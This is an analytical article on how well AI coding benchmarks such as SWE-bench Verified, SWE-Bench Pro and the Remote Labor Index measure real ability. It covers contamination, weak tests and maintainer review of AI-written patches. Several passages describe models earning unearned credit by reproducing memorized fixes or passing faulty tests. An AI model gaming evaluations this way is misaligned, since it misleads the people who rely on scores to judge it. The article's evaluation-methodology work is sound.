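A faulty test that every agent fails lowers all their scores equally and does not affect the ranking. Leaked answers can affect it, because an agent that has memorized the original fix can pass a faulty test that other agents fail. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning mentioned that Django might have added this parameter around version 4.1.

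OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task over 15 turns, trying different ways to elicit memorized details. All three reproduced original fixes or exact wording for some tasks. Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word. Gemini gave details of the description and the fix, including line numbers, from a task's identifier alone.

These examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks. OpenAI didn't publish a count of the affected tasks or a score that excludes them, so the examples don't show how many points the leak added. OpenAI's claim that gains on the benchmark increasingly reflect exposure to it in training is plausible, but this evidence doesn't establish it.

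### Tests that accept bad work

An audit of tasks that agents fail will mostly find tests that are too strict. Tests that are too weak are more likely to be in the tasks that agents pass.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark the company had previously recommended. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 percent in eight months. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The engineers judged that 9.4 percent of the benchmark's tasks had tests that let incomplete solutions pass, compared with 4.1 percent in the agent review.

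An agent that solved every sound task and none of the broken ones would score 73 percent by the first count and 66 percent by the engineers' count. The score of 80.3 percent must therefore include passes on at least 56 broken tasks by the first count, or 105 by the engineers' count. Weak tests can explain some of these passes. In other cases the agent must have guessed or remembered a requirement that the description left out.

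The two kinds of faulty test can be put in one formula. If p is the share of an agent's work that is acceptable, a the share of acceptable work that the tests reject, and b the share of unacceptable work that they accept, then

score = p(1 − a) + (1 − p)b

Suppose the tests fail 10 percent of acceptable work (a) and pass 40 percent of unacceptable work (b). An agent whose work is acceptable 80 percent of the time scores 80, because the two errors cancel. An agent whose work is acceptable 50 percent of the time scores 65. The real difference of 30 points shrinks to 15, because the errors multiply every difference by 1 − a − b. The error rates can also differ between agents. For example, an agent that has seen the answers has a lower a.

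Zhu and colleagues found an extreme case of undeserved credit in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025). In some of τ-bench's airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the database should end up unchanged. An agent that did nothing scored 38 percent on the airline tasks, more than GPT-4o. Benchmark developers can catch this fault with little effort by running a do-nothing agent before they publish.

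### What maintainers accept

METR (2026) tested how much of the code that passes SWE-bench Verified's tests is good enough to use. It paid four maintainers, who decide which changes enter a software project, to review patches for 95 tasks from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest. Five models had written the patches, and 265 of the patches had passed the tests. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed an automated check, but not whether a person or an AI had written them. METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which made the review more lenient than usual.

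The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, which were already part of the projects, and accepted only 68 percent of them. Human reviewers therefore also reject some acceptable work, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68.

The models passed the tests on about 56 percent of the tasks, and the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points lower. The maintainers therefore accepted about 37 percent of the AI patches that had passed, compared with 68 percent of the human patches. After METR's adjustment, roughly half of the passing patches were unacceptable, and the acceptance rate was on average 24.2 points below the pass rate, with a standard error of 2.7 points.

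Some of the rejected patches were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. Others broke unrelated code, and some did not fix the issue, which the tests are meant to check. Models with similar pass rates could also differ in code quality. GPT-5 passed 61 of the tasks and Claude Opus 4 passed 60, but GPT-5's code was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models.

The gap's standard error understates the uncertainty about its size. The 68 percent acceptance rate for human patches is based on 47 patches and has a Wilson interval of 54 to 80 percent, which METR's error bars don't account for. Over that range, the adjusted gap would run from about 17 to 30 points. The gap appeared in all three projects, but three projects and four reviewers are too few to show reliably how large it would be elsewhere. METR also found that acceptance was rising 9.6 points a year more slowly than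 the pass rate, but the evidence for this is weak, with a standard error of 5.5 points. The difference shrinks to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, if the analysis includes only models that were the best available at release.

METR's maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found acceptable work on only one task. This need not contradict OpenAI's audit, because OpenAI's engineers checked whether a test could reject a correct solution, while the maintainers judged whether it had rejected a patch they would have accepted. A patch can fail an unfair test and also be poor. With only 27 tasks, the true share with acceptable work could be as high as 18 percent, and the sample included no tasks from Django, the source of nearly half the benchmark.

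The study's main limitation today is the age of its models. The newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old, and its main improvement over Opus 4 was in code quality, so current agents may do much better. The agents also had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR suggests that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of passing review. Hua's more recent data on merged code do not establish whether current agents do better, because the developers in that study nearly always merged their own changes.

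### Freelance projects judged by people

The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects that a client paid a professional to do, and human reviewers judge whether each result is at least as good as the professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, in a paper of the same name, the best agent met this standard on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The index has 240 projects, so by Wang's rule of thumb a lead of about 6 points would be significant, and Fable 5.2's lead is more than three times that.

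Reviewers can assess design and video work, for which nobody could write a complete set of tests. They can also reject a file that technically meets the brief but no client would accept, and they don't require a function name that the brief never mentioned.

Human judgment has its own errors. Reviewers disagree, as METR's maintainers did with earlier decisions on their own projects. Averaging over more reviewers reduces the error from disagreement, but not the error from a preference they share, such as one for polished presentation. The scale is also hard to interpret. If reviewers never called a tie, a second professional as good as the first would score 50 percent. Allowing ties would raise that figure by an unknown amount, so a score of 41.3 percent could be close to human level or well below it. Testing a second group of professionals on the same projects would show which. The rise since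 2025 is easier to interpret, because a change in reviewers' standards is unlikely to account for 39 points.

### Agents in OpenAI's own research

Companies can also measure how often agents finish the work that employees actually give them. OpenAI did this for its researchers in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on November 18. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports the estimated shares of tasks that agents completed without human intervention:

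| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A team that writes serving code would learn little from the average of the two.

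OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed what they delegate to agents. The figures understate the improvement if researchers gave harder work to better agents, and overstate it if they learned to delegate only what agents do well.

Naam argues from these data and similar data from Google that the best-known charts of AI progress are badly misleading. Naam used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, to estimate METR-style 80 percent time horizons. For the same models, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon in OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model on September 1, the estimate was 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure, which implies an internal horizon of about 12 minutes. Naam also finds that the internal horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted.

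The figures in the table make the 12 minutes look plausible. A METR-style curve through the two October values, using the geometric midpoint of each range, gives an 80 percent horizon of about 16 minutes and a 50 percent horizon of about 2.2 hours. The 50 percent horizon was 51 minutes in March, so it doubled about every five months, close to the pace of METR's chart. The 80 percent horizon rose only from 13 to 16 minutes, because agents improved most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve. A curve through two points is very rough, and the 80 percent figures are extrapolated far below the shortest range. Even so, whether progress in OpenAI's work looks fast or slow seems to depend largely on the choice of success rate.

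The 80 percent horizon also depends on how many tasks nobody could finish. Real assignments can fail because the instructions are unclear or the idea is wrong. If a fifth of assignments fail for such reasons, the 80 percent horizon is zero however good the agent is at the rest. Naam discusses this objection in an addendum, along with the objections that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure and that Anthropic's models may be far ahead of those in the data. A manager should count impossible assignments because they are part of real work, but they are a poor reason to conclude that a model lacks ability.

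The ratios also exaggerate the gap. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes hardly differ in difficulty for AI. If that also holds for research work, the factor of 2.5 between 12 and 30 minutes, which is part of the 133-fold ratio, reflects almost no difference in ability. The remaining factor of 53 is too large for errors in METR's human times to explain, since ErnestScribbler estimated the effect of a plausible shared error at a factor of 2.3.

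Other evidence on real work is mixed. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data in November 2026 and, according to Newsroom America, reported that AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. Davidson (2026) took this as evidence of a much larger speed-up than expected in *Updates from METR report*, written three days before Naam's post. But METR's published report is heavily redacted, and Naam complains that Anthropic made METR remove the most compelling evidence.

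In *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, Grendel1209 (2026) thinks OpenAI's data count against that conclusion. Researchers' use of agents rose by about 900 percent from July, while the number of experiments per researcher levelled off. But experiments may be limited by computing power instead of labour, and OpenAI's researchers do find the agents useful. In response to a hypothetical question, the median researcher said they would give up 30 percent of their team's computing power or 40 percent of its staff to keep the agents.

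On balance, Naam is right that a horizon measured on a benchmark doesn't carry over to research work of the same length. The claim that real capability is improving slowly has much weaker support.

### Why the scores are still informative

Benchmark scores still have some value despite these faults, and METR says that benchmarks can help to compare models. Scores on different benchmarks tend to rise together, which is why CAISI and Epoch AI can combine them on one scale.

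Correlation between benchmarks is only moderate evidence of validity, because benchmarks can share faults. For example, most use automatic grading, and companies train models on problems that software can grade. The stronger evidence is that work judged in other ways has improved at the same time. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year, and agents' success on two-to-four-hour tasks at OpenAI doubled in seven months.

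A high score can also support a sufficiently narrow claim. SWE-bench Verified's reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code could fix 39 percent of the issues in under 15 minutes and another 52 percent within an hour. Brand and Denain report that 87 percent of the issues are bug fixes and that half date from 2020 or earlier. They concluded that near-perfect scores would be strong evidence that models can fix small and medium-sized issues in Python projects, but not that they can design systems or work from vague requirements. OpenAI's later findings weaken even the first conclusion, since models could earn part of a near-perfect score from memory.

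Hidden tests reduce that problem. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a programme, announced on July 27, 2026, in which developers can submit models for NIST to test on secret data. Researchers can also contribute new datasets and have NIST run leading models on them. Participation is voluntary. The first tests cover models that process images and text, in quantum science, genomics and public-safety video, so they provide little evidence about coding agents yet. NIST warns that performance on so few datasets may not predict performance in other applications.

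Keeping tests secret does not make them better. On SWE-Bench Pro, OpenAI found much less leakage than on SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix, but about 30 percent of the tasks were broken. Auditors found those faults by reading the tests and the models' attempts, which outsiders can't do if the tests are secret. A secret benchmark therefore needs independent reviewers with access to it.

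### What a pass rate leaves out

For a team choosing a coding product, the findings suggest several qualities to measure separately:

| Quality | Evidence that a pass rate can miss it | How a team can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing the actual problem | Maintainers found passing patches that did not resolve the issue | Have engineers review a sample of passing work |
| Leaving other code intact | Some passing patches broke unrelated code | Run the project's full set of tests, since SWE-bench Verified runs only some of them |
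| Code that others can maintain | GPT-5 and Opus 4 had similar pass rates but different code quality | Use the project's own reviewers, without telling them which agent wrote the code |
| Responding to feedback | METR's agents had one attempt and no comments | Record the time and rounds of review until a patch is acceptable |
| Suitability for the team's work | Success at OpenAI ranged from 79 to 25 percent by type of task | Report each type of task separately |
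| Cost | OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October | Divide total spending, including staff time, by the number of acceptable results |

A team doesn't have to review every attempt to find out how much acceptable work an agent produces. It can take random samples of the attempts that passed and those that failed, and then calculate

acceptable share = score × (acceptable share of passes) + (1 − score) × (acceptable share of failures)

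Suppose an agent scores 80 percent on 500 tasks. Engineers review 50 of its passes and accept 30, then review 20 of its failures and accept one. The estimated share of tasks with acceptable work is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.05, or 49 percent, with a 95 percent margin of about 11 points. Reviewing 200 passes instead of 50 would reduce the margin to about 6 points. A larger sample would not correct the engineers' errors, so the team should also mix in some human work it has already accepted, as METR did, to see how often the engineers reject it.
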